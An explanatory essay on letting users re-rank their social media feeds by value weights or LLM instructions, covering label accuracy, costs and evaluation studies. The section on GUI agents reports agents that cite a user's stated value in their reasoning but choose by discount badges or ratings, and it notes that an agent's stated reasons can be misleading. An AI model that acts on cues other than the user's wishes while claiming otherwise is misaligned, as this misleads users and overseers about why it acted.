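| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, universal concern, preservation of nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |
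| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, resources (wealth), face (reputation) | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Self-directed thought, self-directed action, stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism | Conservation |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity, interpersonal conformity, humility | Openness to change |

Alexandria's 78 values cover a wider range, but they come with no account of which ones conflict. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues wanted such an account because a feed has limited space, so promoting one value usually means giving up some of another. Yet their ranking formula doesn't use the circle. A user can set both tradition and self-directed thought to the maximum without being warned that few posts will express both. The researchers acknowledge that separate sliders hid some of these conflicts.

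The weights people choose also match their values only roughly. Among 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between their weights and their answers to Schwartz's questionnaire was 0.39. One participant in a separate set of interviews cared about nature but lowered its weight because she expected people on Twitter to "amplify the worst part of it".

### From labels to scores

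GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scores each post. It receives the post's text, pictures and link descriptions, along with definitions of the 19 values and two example posts that the researchers labelled. It returns a label from 0 to 6 for each value. A 1 means the post expresses the value slightly, and a 6 means it does so strongly. A 0 means the post either doesn't express the value or contradicts it.

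The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. If $w_v$ is the weight on value $v$ and $\ell_{iv}$ is the label of post $i$ for that value, the post's score is

$$s_i = \sum_{v=1}^{19} w_v\,\ell_{iv}$$

The program sorts the posts by score, highest first, and leaves tied posts in the platform's order.

Suppose Ana sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and stimulation to −0.5, and leaves the other values at 0.

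| Post | Caring | Achievement | Stimulation | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a neighbour organises lifts to hospital | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 + 0 − 1 | 3 |
| B: a friend passes her exams | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 + 2.5 − 0 | 2.5 |
| C: a stuntman jumps off a bridge for charity | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 + 1 − 3 | 0 |

Ties are common because the labels are whole numbers and most of them are 0. If Ana set only one weight, for preservation of nature, and 8 of 210 posts expressed it, those 8 would come first. The other 12 places in a feed of 20 would go to the posts X had ranked highest among the remaining 202. So when she sets few weights, or the value she weights is rare, the platform recommender still determines much of what she sees.

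### How accurate the labels are

Post A leads post B by half a point. If GPT-4o had given A a 3 for caring instead of a 4, A would have scored 2 and B would have come first.

Errors of this size are common. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels for 4,562 posts (their appendix gives 4,503), each labelled by at least four people. GPT-4o's labels differed from the mean human label by 0.95 points on average, while a single person's label differed from the mean of the others by 1.07 points. GPT-4o did slightly worse than a single person on achievement, stimulation and personal security. Its average error on caring was 1.31 points, although people disagreed even more on that value.

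The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how often such errors put two posts in the wrong order. The root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large mistakes, are 1.77 for caring, 1.58 for achievement and 1.53 for stimulation. If errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the gap between two scores under Ana's weights would typically be off by about 2.9 points. A post that scores half a point higher than another would then belong below it about 43% of the time, and a post that scores three points higher would belong below it about 15% of the time. The exact order of the top few posts is therefore unreliable. The feed as a whole can still shift toward the user's values, and participants could usually tell a feed ranked this way from X's own.

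The comparison with the mean human label also leaves out how much people differ. The human labels used in this check come from *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025). In one example from that paper, everyone who labelled a post saying that not all disabilities are visible saw universal concern in it and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. For eight of the 19 values, how much people held the value themselves helped predict whether they would see it in a post.

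Epstein and colleagues compared how different raters ordered the 19 values within each post, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation.

| Compared with one person's labels | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given no examples | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other people | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after further training | 0.294 |
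| The same model, adjusted to the person | 0.334 |

By this measure, GPT-4o agrees with a person less than another person does, although by average error it agrees more. Both results can be right, because a scorer that gives middling labels stays close to the average even if it often misjudges which values stand out in a post. The correlation is also a harsh test, because most labels are 0 and a one-point change can move a value past many others.

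The researchers did the further training on 600 posts on which people had agreed most. They then adjusted the model's labels to each person using 25 questions, each asking how strongly a post reflected a particular value. They chose posts that had divided people in an earlier test. The adjustment would help Ana if the scorer's labels for "caring" didn't match what she means by the word, but she would have to answer 25 questions about other people's posts as well as set her weights.

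### Newer scorers

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested only GPT-4o. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on newer models. It tested 21 models on 1,000 short Russian texts. The models had to identify which of the ten values in the older version of Schwartz's theory each text mainly expressed. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, matched the reference answer 85.9% of the time. The average for the 20 models that reliably gave usable answers was 68.3%.

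About half of the wrong labels were neighbouring values, twice as many as the researchers would expect from chance and the labels each model used most. These errors do little harm if Ana gives neighbouring values similar weights. But some errors ran mainly in one direction. The models labelled universalism (concern for everyone) as benevolence (concern for people close to you) in 29.5% of cases, and made the opposite mistake in 2.9%. If such a model scored posts for Ana, her weight on benevolence would also promote campaigns for equal rights, which she may not want.

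The confusions also varied greatly between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mistook universalism for benevolence 80% of the time. If Ana's program switched to a new scorer, her feed could change even though her weights stayed the same. Before switching, a builder should label the same set of posts with both scorers and show her any large differences.

This task differed from labelling a feed because each text had one main value and the models didn't have to judge its strength. Alexandria's scorer, which was 81.2% accurate on whether a value is present, also used a simpler scale of only three levels. It is still unclear how well the newest models assign labels from 0 to 6.

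### Where adding up goes wrong

The formula would have problems even if every label were correct. One is that a score of 0 can mean either that a post goes against a value or that it has nothing to do with it. A post sneering at people who use food banks gets 0 for caring, and so does a photo of a sandwich. Ana's weight on caring can't move the photo above the sneering post, so the two stay in the order X gave them.

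*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a scorer that separates the two cases. One model identifies which of Schwartz's values a text mentions, and another classifies the text as encouraging the value (+1), discouraging it (−1) or discussing it neutrally (0). On 240 examples, the scorer's chance-corrected agreement with human labels was about 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Combining this score with a measure of strength would give labels from −6 to 6 and place the sneer below the sandwich.

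But signed labels cause trouble when a weight is negative. Suppose Ana lowers her weight for achievement to −0.5 because she is tired of boasting. A post that attacks ambition might have a label of −4, and multiplying the two gives +2. Her feed would fill with attacks on ambition when she only wanted less talk about it. The program would need to ask Ana whether she wants less of the subject or more opposition to it.

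Adding also favours posts that express many values at once. If Ana sets caring, tolerance, dependability and universal concern to 1, a vague appeal for kindness with a label of 3 on each scores 12. A moving account of nursing a parent, with 6 for caring and 0 for the rest, scores 6. The four values are closely related, so the formula may count nearly the same quality four times.

The re-ranked feeds in the study followed this pattern. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues added up the value labels in each feed, giving more weight to posts near the top. After re-ranking, the totals rose for all the values as posts with higher labels moved up. The average rise was 4.47 points for self-transcendence and 1.27 for its opposite, self-enhancement.

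A builder could count only each post's largest contribution, or divide the sum by the number of values the post expresses. Dividing would give the appeal a score of 3 and the nursing story a score of 6. But it would penalise a post that combines several things Ana wants, so the better rule depends on what she meant by raising four sliders.

In a weighted sum, enough of one quality can also make up for any amount of another. Post C has the highest possible label for excitement, which Ana wants to avoid, yet it ties with the sandwich post at 0. If its caring label were 6 instead of 2, it would score 4 and rank first.

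A separate weight on each value also can't express a condition. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of someone who wants posts about caring and societal security only when the subject is politics. Adding a weight for each pair of values would let two values count for more together than they do separately. But 19 values form 171 pairs, which is far too many for sliders, and pair weights still couldn't express this example because politics isn't one of the values.

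### Letting a model order the list

The alternative is to give a language model the whole list and an instruction in ordinary words. A well-documented example is iAgent, which Sato compared with AgentRecommender. *InstructAgent* (Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic version and one that stores information about the user.

The basic version has three parts, all using a language model:

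1. A parser reads the instruction, writes down background knowledge that might help, and can decide to search the web. For a request for a light novel, it might list the kinds of plot and tone to look for.
2. A re-ranker reads this knowledge, the user's history and a description of each item, then writes out the items in a new order.
3. A checking step compares the new list with the original. If the model has dropped or invented an item, the re-ranker tries again.

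The version with memory also writes a profile of the user. A model predicts which of two items the user would prefer, where one is an item the user chose and the other is random. The model then receives the right answer, with the user's review if there is one, and revises the profile. When a new instruction arrives, another step extracts the relevant parts of the profile and history. The memory depends only on this user's behaviour, so people with more common tastes can't distort it.

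Xu and colleagues tested both versions on data about Amazon books, Amazon films and television, Goodreads books and Yelp businesses. Each test list contained one item that the user later chose and nine random ones. The table shows how often each system ranked the chosen item first, which would happen 10% of the time by chance.

| Data | SASRec, a conventional recommender | Best comparison system | iAgent, basic | iAgent with memory |
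|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 11.1% | 30.7% | 31.9% | 35.1% |
| Amazon films and television | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.2% | 46.4% |
| Goodreads | 18.5% | 21.6% | 23.6% | 31.0% |
| Yelp | 12.6% | 33.1% | 37.4% | 39.2% |

The version with memory improved on the strongest earlier system by an average of 16.6% across the paper's ranking measures. It was also better than the comparison systems at demoting irrelevant items inserted as advertisements. These items were a different kind of product from the rest of the list, such as a film among books, so they were easier to spot than an advertisement that resembles an ordinary post.

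The main weakness of these results is that GPT-4o-mini, not users, wrote the instructions. It based them on reviews, which may have included the review of the correct item, and used a random persona to vary the style. One instruction, for a feel-good book about athletic fashion, includes the phrase "the monotony of car-centric society". The researchers removed many instructions that revealed the answer, but even a vague one might contain hints that a real request would lack. SASRec did not receive the instructions, so its low scores reflect missing information as well as a different method. Picking the correct item out of ten is also much easier than ordering 200 posts that X has already selected to interest Ana.

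### Weights or instructions

Ana can write an instruction with exceptions that a set of weights can't express, as her request about outrage and politics showed, and she can name people, places and formats. With sliders, she has to translate these wishes into value weights. One participant raised the weight on achievement to get more posts about AI. This worked, but it also brought up a motivational speaker. He happened to like the speaker, but other users might not have.

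Weights rank posts more consistently than a model that orders the list directly. Once the program has stored the posts' labels, the same weights always give the same order, and raising the weight on caring can't move a post below one that expresses less of it. A model that orders the list directly guarantees neither. If Ana adds a sentence about gardening, two political posts may swap places. The weighted order can still change if the posts are relabelled, because GPT-4o labelled them at a setting that adds some randomness, so a second run could produce different labels.

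Long lists make this worse. Xu and colleagues found that the version with memory dropped or invented items more often than the others, which they attribute to its longer input. The checking step cut such errors at least twentyfold, but it checks only that every item is present, not whether the order makes sense. Language models can also favour items for reasons unrelated to the instruction, such as their position in the list, and Xu and colleagues don't report whether the program gives the same ranking when the list starts in a different order.

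A weighted sum is also easier to explain. The program can show Ana that post A scored 4 for caring and lost 1 for stimulation, and she can see which slider would change the result. But she can't see why the model gave the post a 4, and some participants found it hard to predict what moving a slider would do. An instruction is easier to read than 19 numbers, and the model can generate a reason for each placement, but even a plausible reason may not be why the model placed the post there.

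Neither paper compares the two methods on the same feed. The evidence best fits a combination in which labels and weights cut 200 posts to about 40, and a model that reads Ana's written profile orders those. Large gaps in score are fairly reliable, so the weights would be suited to the first cut. The model would then rank the posts with close scores, from a list short enough for it to handle.

### Hard limits and variety

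Some of Ana's wishes, such as "never show me videos of injuries" or "no more than two posts from one account", shouldn't depend on a score. The program treats them as hard limits, which no other quality of a post can outweigh, and applies them with ordinary code after the ranking.

Limits are only as reliable as the information behind them. Code can count posts by one author without error. But if Ana bans every post with a stimulation label of 5 or more, a one-point mistake in the label can remove a post she would have liked. With a weight of −0.5 instead of a ban, the same mistake lowers the post's score by only half a point. Limits therefore suit facts such as author, date and language, and qualities that the scorer rarely gets wrong. For less certain cases, the program could collapse the post behind a short description instead of removing it.

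Variety needs a rule of its own, since no value label can capture it. Twenty posts about the same fundraiser may each deserve a 6 for caring. A simple remedy is to choose posts one at a time and penalise any that resemble those already chosen. At each step, the program picks the post with the highest

$$s_i - \lambda \max_{j \in S} \text{sim}(i,j)$$

where $S$ is the set of posts chosen so far, $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity between two posts on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

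Suppose three posts about the fundraiser score 6, 5.5 and 5, an explanation of a planning decision scores 4, and news about the library scores 3. Sorting by score puts all three fundraiser posts first. Now suppose $\lambda$ is 3, each pair of fundraiser posts has a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0. After the program picks the best fundraiser post, the scores of the other two fall to 2.8 and 2.3, so the planning explanation comes second and the library news third.

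Quotas are easier to explain. *A Survey on LLM-powered Agents for Recommender Systems* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a recommendation with five articles on new language models, three introductions to machine learning and two pieces on AI's effect on society. Ana could set similar quotas for local news, posts from friends and everything else. The program also needs a rule for when it can't meet a quota. Showing a shorter feed is usually better than filling the places with posts that break one of her limits.

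Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a different kind of limit, on the user. To reduce the risk of filter bubbles, a platform could stop people from raising or lowering a value much further than most users do. It could also add posts that express opposing values but are still appreciated by many people. A platform might justify these measures as protecting public debate. They are harder to justify in a program that Ana installed to carry out her own wishes, unless she can see them and turn them off.

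### What scoring costs

Companies charge for language models by the token, which is about three-quarters of a word, and price input and output separately. The instructions, definitions and examples in the prompt that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues published come to roughly 940 tokens. A typical post adds about 60, and the 19 labels take about 150 tokens of output. Labelling 200 posts one at a time therefore takes about 200,000 input tokens and 30,000 output tokens.

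The table shows the estimated cost of one such session at OpenAI's 2024 prices. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and the smaller GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 and $0.60. Prices change often, and the estimates change with them.

| Method, for 200 posts | Tokens read | Tokens written | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one post per request | 200,000 | 30,000 | $0.80 | $0.048 |
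| Label 20 posts per request | 21,400 | 30,000 | $0.35 | $0.021 |
| The same, writing only labels above 0 | 21,400 | 8,000 | $0.13 | $0.008 |
| Order the whole list from a profile and history | 16,000 | 1,000 | $0.05 | $0.003 |

At two sessions a day, the first method would cost about $48 a month with GPT-4o and $2.90 with the smaller model. The third would cost about $8 with GPT-4o and 50 cents with the smaller model. Including pictures would raise these costs, as would using a model that reasons at length before answering, because it would write many more tokens. Putting several posts in one request may affect the labels, so a builder would have to check accuracy again.

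Ordering the whole list is the cheapest method for one person, because the model writes so little. But every change to Ana's instruction means paying for a new ordering. With stored labels, she can move the sliders as often as she likes at no extra cost. An operator can also share labels between users, because the labels describe the post, not the reader. If 1,000 people see the same public post, the operator pays to label it once. The personal adjustment that Epstein and colleagues tested keeps most of this saving, because it starts from shared labels and needs no further calls to a language model. An operator shouldn't share labels for private posts, so each of those posts costs the full amount to label.

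### What can run on Ana's device

Almost everything except the language model can run on an ordinary phone, because the weighted sum, limits, variety rule and personal adjustment are simple calculations. Ana's weights and profile could stay on her device even if a company labels the posts. But if an outside model orders the list, the program has to send it her instruction along with the posts.

Running the scorer locally is harder. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a 26-billion-parameter model such as Gemma-4-26B needs about 13 gigabytes of memory, which is feasible on a well-equipped laptop but too much for most phones. Xu and colleagues suggest training models with two or three billion parameters to re-rank lists. These models would need about 1.5 gigabytes. Neither they nor Jahanbakhsh and colleagues have tested such a model, so its accuracy on feed posts is unknown.

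Speed is also a problem. Suppose a laptop can read 500 tokens a second and write 20 a second. The third method in the table would then take more than seven minutes, nearly all of it spent writing labels. The program could label posts in the background before Ana opens her feed, but it would miss the newest ones.

A builder could avoid most of the delay by training a small model to output the 19 numbers directly, using labels from a large model as examples. The small model would only have to read the posts, which would take about 24 seconds at the same speed, and it could start with the first screen while Ana waits. It would copy the large model's mistakes and also make some of its own. The program could send the public posts with the least certain scores to a larger model and keep the private ones on the device.

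## Testing what the feed does for its user and for other people

Suppose Ana's program now runs quickly and cheaply enough for her to use it every day. Its developer could call it a success because posts about caring have moved up in her feed, because Ana likes it, or because she has stopped insulting strangers. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, and this table lists them from easiest to hardest to collect.

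| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ranking follow Ana's settings? | Posts labelled with the values she raised move up | The labels may not match what she means |
| Can she recognise her feed? | She picks it out of two unlabelled feeds | She may not want to read it |
| Does she prefer it after weeks of use? | She keeps it when she could easily switch back | It may do her no good |
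| Is she better off? | She regrets less of the time she spends on it | Other people may pay for her gain |
| Are other people unharmed? | Her conduct towards them and the quality of public debate get no worse | The harm may appear only when many people use such feeds |

A feed can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Ana could recognise her feed at once but still find it dull. A feed can also change how people feel without their noticing any difference in it.

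### Whether the ranking follows the settings

A developer can check with a few test cases that a weighted sum responds correctly to Ana's sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured how far the new order departed from X's. They took 188 feeds from the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders and compared each with X's ranking. Their measure, Kendall's tau, uses the number of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$):

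$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

The average was 0.06, so the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values people want to see. But a random shuffle would also score about 0, so the average shows that the sliders changed the feed a lot, not whether they changed it in the way people wanted.

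The totals of value labels give more detail on the direction of the change. They rose most for caring and its neighbours on Schwartz's circle. A total of 42.4 would mean that all 20 posts expressed a value as strongly as possible. In X's order, hedonism scored 8.86 and stimulation 7.13. Values with a personal focus averaged 4.14, and those with a social focus 1.55. However, GPT-4o supplied the labels for both the ranking and the measurement, so this check can't detect its own mistakes.

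### Agents that name a value and then ignore it

When a browsing agent chooses for Ana, no formula connects her instruction to the result, so its developer has to observe what it does. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's Operator and agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on copies of well-known websites. The 14 tasks included buying milk, booking a flight and choosing a café to work in.

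Some instructions named one of six broad values, such as tradition or frugality, which the agent had to interpret. Others named one of six concrete preferences, such as vegan food, which often corresponded to a filter or label on the page. The rest gave only the task. The researchers analysed 427 runs, about 76% of the total, after excluding those in which the agent never reached the final page.

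The stated values and preferences influenced the agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the steps taken in two runs had an average similarity of 0.17 when the runs had the same value or preference, and 0.08 when they had different ones. When the instruction mentioned no value, the agents tended to favour low prices and popular items. The headphones they chose were cheaper than about 90% of those on offer.

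But the agents sometimes named the user's value in their written reasoning and then acted on something else. One planned to find a long-established café for a user who cared about tradition, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Agents shopping for a frugal user consistently chose the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less.

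GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps to complete a task with such badges when it had a value to follow, and 5.9 steps to complete one without them. DeepSeek and Claude showed similar drops, while Operator's was smaller and could have been due to chance. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so this comparison is partly between different tasks, but the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for task type.

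None of the tasks involved a social media feed, and newer agents may be harder to distract than the ones tested, which are all more than a year old. But like counts and "trending" labels on X closely resemble bestseller badges. An agent could pick the most popular post about planning and report that it chose the post for its clear explanation. Developers can test for this by giving the agent the same posts with and without like counts and comparing its choices, rather than relying on its stated reasons.

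### Whether users can recognise their feed

Asking people to compare finished feeds can reveal mistakes that don't show up in the scorer's own labels. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments of this kind with American X users recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

In the first, 141 people filled in a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values and installed an extension that collected posts from their own X feeds. Each person then made four comparisons, one for each of their highest-ranked values that at least one collected post expressed. For each comparison, the researchers ranked a fresh set of up to 270 posts by that value alone. They showed the top 20 next to the top 20 in X's order, unlabeled and on randomly assigned sides. They defined the value and asked which feed contained more content reflecting it.

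Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of the 564 comparisons, when guessing would have given 50%. About 37% of participants got all four of their comparisons right, which only 6% would manage by guessing. Some values were much easier to recognise than others.

| Value | People tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% |
| Universal concern | 55 | 89.1% |
| Achievement | 30 | 86.7% |
| Self-directed thought | 84 | 72.6% |
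| Stimulation | 18 | 66.7% |
| Self-directed action | 71 | 62.0% |
| Interpersonal conformity | 17 | 47.1% |

The results for stimulation, interpersonal conformity and resources were not reliably better than chance. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that some values are harder to explain to people new to the theory. Another possible reason is that X's own ranking already favours stimulation, so re-ranking by it makes less difference.

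This experiment mainly tests whether GPT-4o uses "caring" in roughly the same sense as people do. It doesn't test whether people want more caring content, since someone with no interest in nature could probably still pick out the feed full of forests.

The second experiment gave 250 people sliders for all 19 values. Some could move all of them, and the others had a limit of between one and five. They then saw four new pairs of feeds, each made from about 210 fresh posts, and said which feed in each pair used their settings. People who had changed one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had changed more than one.

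These percentages include lucky guesses. If people either recognise their feed or pick at random, and $k$ is the share of comparisons in which they recognise it, the share of correct answers is

$$c = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad k = 2c - 1$$

| Feed ranked by | Correct | Recognised, without lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One value from the questionnaire | 76.1% | 52% |
| One slider the user changed | 72.6% | 45% |
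| Several sliders the user changed | 61.5% | 23% |

On this simple model, people who changed several sliders recognised the result less than a quarter of the time. The comparison between one slider and several was exploratory, and recognition didn't clearly keep falling as people changed more sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think it is harder to keep several values in mind at once. Another possible explanation is that a feed ranked by many values contains too little of each to stand out. In that case the feed has become less distinctive, whereas under the researchers' explanation it may still serve the user well. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

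The researchers also asked 69 more people to compare their feed with a random shuffle of the same posts, to check whether people had succeeded just by spotting X's usual mix of posts and choosing the other feed. Those who could move one slider were right 71.1% of the time, and those who could move all 19 were right 69.4%, so people weren't just picking whichever feed looked less like X. People with all 19 sliders had scored only 61.0% against X's order, perhaps because that order already reflects some of what they want.

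It is harder to say whether people set the sliders correctly. The settings correlated positively with the questionnaire answers for 93.6% of participants, but the average correlation was only 0.39. A loose match isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, the participant who lowered the weight on nature did care about it. Participants reported no significant difference in effort between the versions, though some with only a few sliders wanted more, and some with all 19 felt overwhelmed.

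### Whether users would keep it

Participants said which feed matched a value or their settings, not which one they would rather read, and each experiment took place in a single session. The results therefore don't show that people were satisfied with their feeds, would still endorse them a month later, or would be better off for using them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues call for a longer study to find out whether and when people would choose such a feed.

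A longer study would also show how X's recommender responds. If Ana's program promotes posts about caring and she likes more of them, X may learn to supply more. Her feed might then be better in the second month than on the first day, without any change to her settings. But if X learns from the few furious posts she still replies to, the program will have more to filter out.

Bonsai's trial, which lasted 12 days on average, came closer to normal use but had no comparison group. A stronger trial could randomly assign people to X's own ranking, a feed ranked by their own weights, or a feed ranked by another participant's weights. The last two feeds would both be new to participants, so if people given their own weights stayed longer than people given someone else's, novelty could not explain the difference.

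After a month, the researchers could ask everyone to choose a feed, then check a month later whether they were still using it. Everyone has to make an active choice, because many people would otherwise keep whatever is already installed.

### Regret and long-term value

A feed that Ana keeps for a year may still not be good for her, since people also keep bad habits. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a short policy note, proposes judging recommenders by people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". It treats the preferences people state through controls and settings as the best evidence of these. Since only a fraction of users use such controls, the note also accepts the accounts people choose to follow, surveys, and predictions from other people's survey answers. Another option is to ask a small group of users to discuss in depth what the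 recommender should aim for, and to apply their conclusions to everyone.

Testing an intermediary requires evidence that it didn't use to build the feed, which rules out some of the evidence above. If Ana's program ranks posts by her stated preferences, showing that the feed matches them proves little about whether those preferences were good ones.

Regret is a promising measure. According to the note, a platform is failing its users' long-term preferences when meaningful numbers of them regret their experiences or report a loss of self-control, and outsiders can check a platform's claims by surveying users about regret. The note doesn't provide survey questions or specify how many people would count as a meaningful number. Ana might be asked, "How much of the time you spent on your feed this week do you wish you had spent differently?" and "How often did you stay longer than you meant to?"

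Tests should measure regret separately from unpleasant feelings. News of a war may upset Ana, but she may still be glad she read it. An hour of funny videos may cheer her up but leave her wishing she had gone to bed. A program that minimised her anger would hide the war news, and one that maximised her enjoyment would show her more videos.

Regret is also easy to misread. If Ana uses her feed for ten minutes a week instead of ten hours, she will regret less time in total even if the feed is no better, so researchers should also measure regret per hour. People may report regret because they think they should feel it. If Ana installed the program to stop wasting time, she may also want to believe that it worked. Researchers could partly correct for this by telling participants that the study compares several versions of a feed, without saying which version each person has.

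Some of Ana's aims can be tested more directly. If she asked for local politics, a researcher could quiz her after two months on what the council had decided and compare her answers with those of people who kept X's ranking. This would show whether the feed had informed her, which her satisfaction and regret can't show.

### A field experiment on hostile political posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked people's X feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without X's help. Their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), provides strong evidence that re-ranking can change how people feel about others. The details are in their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

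The researchers wanted to change people's exposure to "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity". They took eight categories from an earlier study, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or political violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A language model identified the political posts in each feed and counted how many categories each post expressed. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Before the researchers changed anything, these posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

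The 1,256 people who completed the study were all Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political. They used X on a computer with an extension that left every feed unchanged for three days, then re-ranked some feeds for the next seven.

The study had two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91.2% compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23.1%.

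Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) in short in-feed surveys and again the day after the experiment ended. The in-feed surveys also included questions about emotions. The table shows the difference from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
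|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

Reducing hostile posts and increasing them moved feelings in opposite directions, so the two experiments support each other. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But the effects on warmth are small, and the intervals for the final survey nearly reach zero.

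The researchers compare the size of the 2.11-point change with three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. The comparison doesn't show how long the change lasts, and Beckwith's news release about the study, *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, notes that nobody knows whether the effects persist. The emotional changes seem to have been brief, because the final survey found no significant difference in the emotions people associated with social media.

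The re-ranking had no statistically significant effect on time spent on X or on posts, replies, reposts or likes. This is encouraging for platform operators worried about losing engagement, though the data don't rule out some effect. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they viewed, against 0.52% in their control group, but the study was too small to show whether this gap was due to chance. The researchers measured participants' feelings but not how they treated anyone outside X, so the study provides little evidence about conduct.

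Most participants (74.2%) said the extension had no noticeable effect on their experience. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that "basically you can't notice anything" about the re-ranking. This makes the results more credible, because people who can't tell what is being tested are less likely to give the answers they think the researchers want.

The main difference from Ana's program is that the researchers, not the participants, chose which value to act on and in which direction. The experiment shows that reducing hostile content can make people feel warmer towards their opponents, but not that people would ask for less of it. The results suggest that if Ana told her program to find the best attacks on the politician she dislikes, she would grow a little colder towards his supporters.

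Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker point out, in a commentary that Beckwith quotes, that findings about Facebook may not apply to TikTok, and that findings about Twitter from four years ago may not describe X today.

### Whether user-set feeds would divide the public

Hogg and colleagues list polarisation, echo chambers and fragmented norms among the risks of middleware. This worry depends on three premises: people will choose content they agree with, this will isolate them from people who think differently, and their isolation will harm public debate.

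The simulation by Milli and colleagues is good evidence that people often prefer political content from their own side. Value settings could favour a user's own side less, because someone can ask for more caring and less dominance without asking for a party. One of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' interviewees hoped the sliders would bring up opposing views without the "rage-bait". But political groups differ in their values, so someone who raises tradition and lowers equality may get mostly conservative posts without choosing a side. The first premise is therefore plausible, though less certain for value settings than for judgements about individual posts.

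Preferring agreeable content doesn't necessarily isolate anyone. Ana also talks to colleagues, listens to the radio and reads posts that her program doesn't rank. Without the program, she would see X's own feed, which X already personalises using her past reactions. If opponents' posts fall from 30% of her feed to 20%, she still sees plenty of them, but a fall to zero would be serious. A developer could measure this share before and after re-ranking, along with how many of the week's main news stories reach her.

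The second premise is stronger for the agent that Lazar and colleagues describe, which would gather material from many networks and websites into one digest. If Ana got nearly all her news from that digest, a single value model would shape all of it. A narrow setting that does little harm on X could then leave her with no other source to correct it.

The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Piccardi and colleagues cite one experiment in which seeing more from the other party reduced polarisation and another in which it increased polarisation. They also cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election that found no evidence that exposure to like-minded sources affected political attitudes. Their own results suggest that the tone of political posts may matter more than which side posted them. If Ana filters out abuse from both sides, she may see fewer posts by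 her opponents and still think better of them.

These experiments don't rule out harm to public debate, which requires people to know their opponents' reasons and agree on some basic facts, as well as to feel warmly toward each other. Most such experiments change the feeds of a small number of people while their friends, newspapers and politicians carry on as before. If most voters had feeds built around their own values, politicians might stop addressing anyone outside their own camp, and a trial with a thousand people would not detect this.

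Lazar and colleagues raise a related problem of trust. If people believe that an algorithm directs their opponents' attention, they may attribute disagreement to manipulation rather than sincere differences of opinion. User-set feeds could help, because an opponent who chose her own settings is harder to dismiss as manipulated. They could also reduce trust further if people concluded that their opponents had deliberately shut out the truth.

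For now, fragmentation is a weak objection to a re-ranker that few people use. It would become much stronger if most people relied on a single agent for nearly everything they read.

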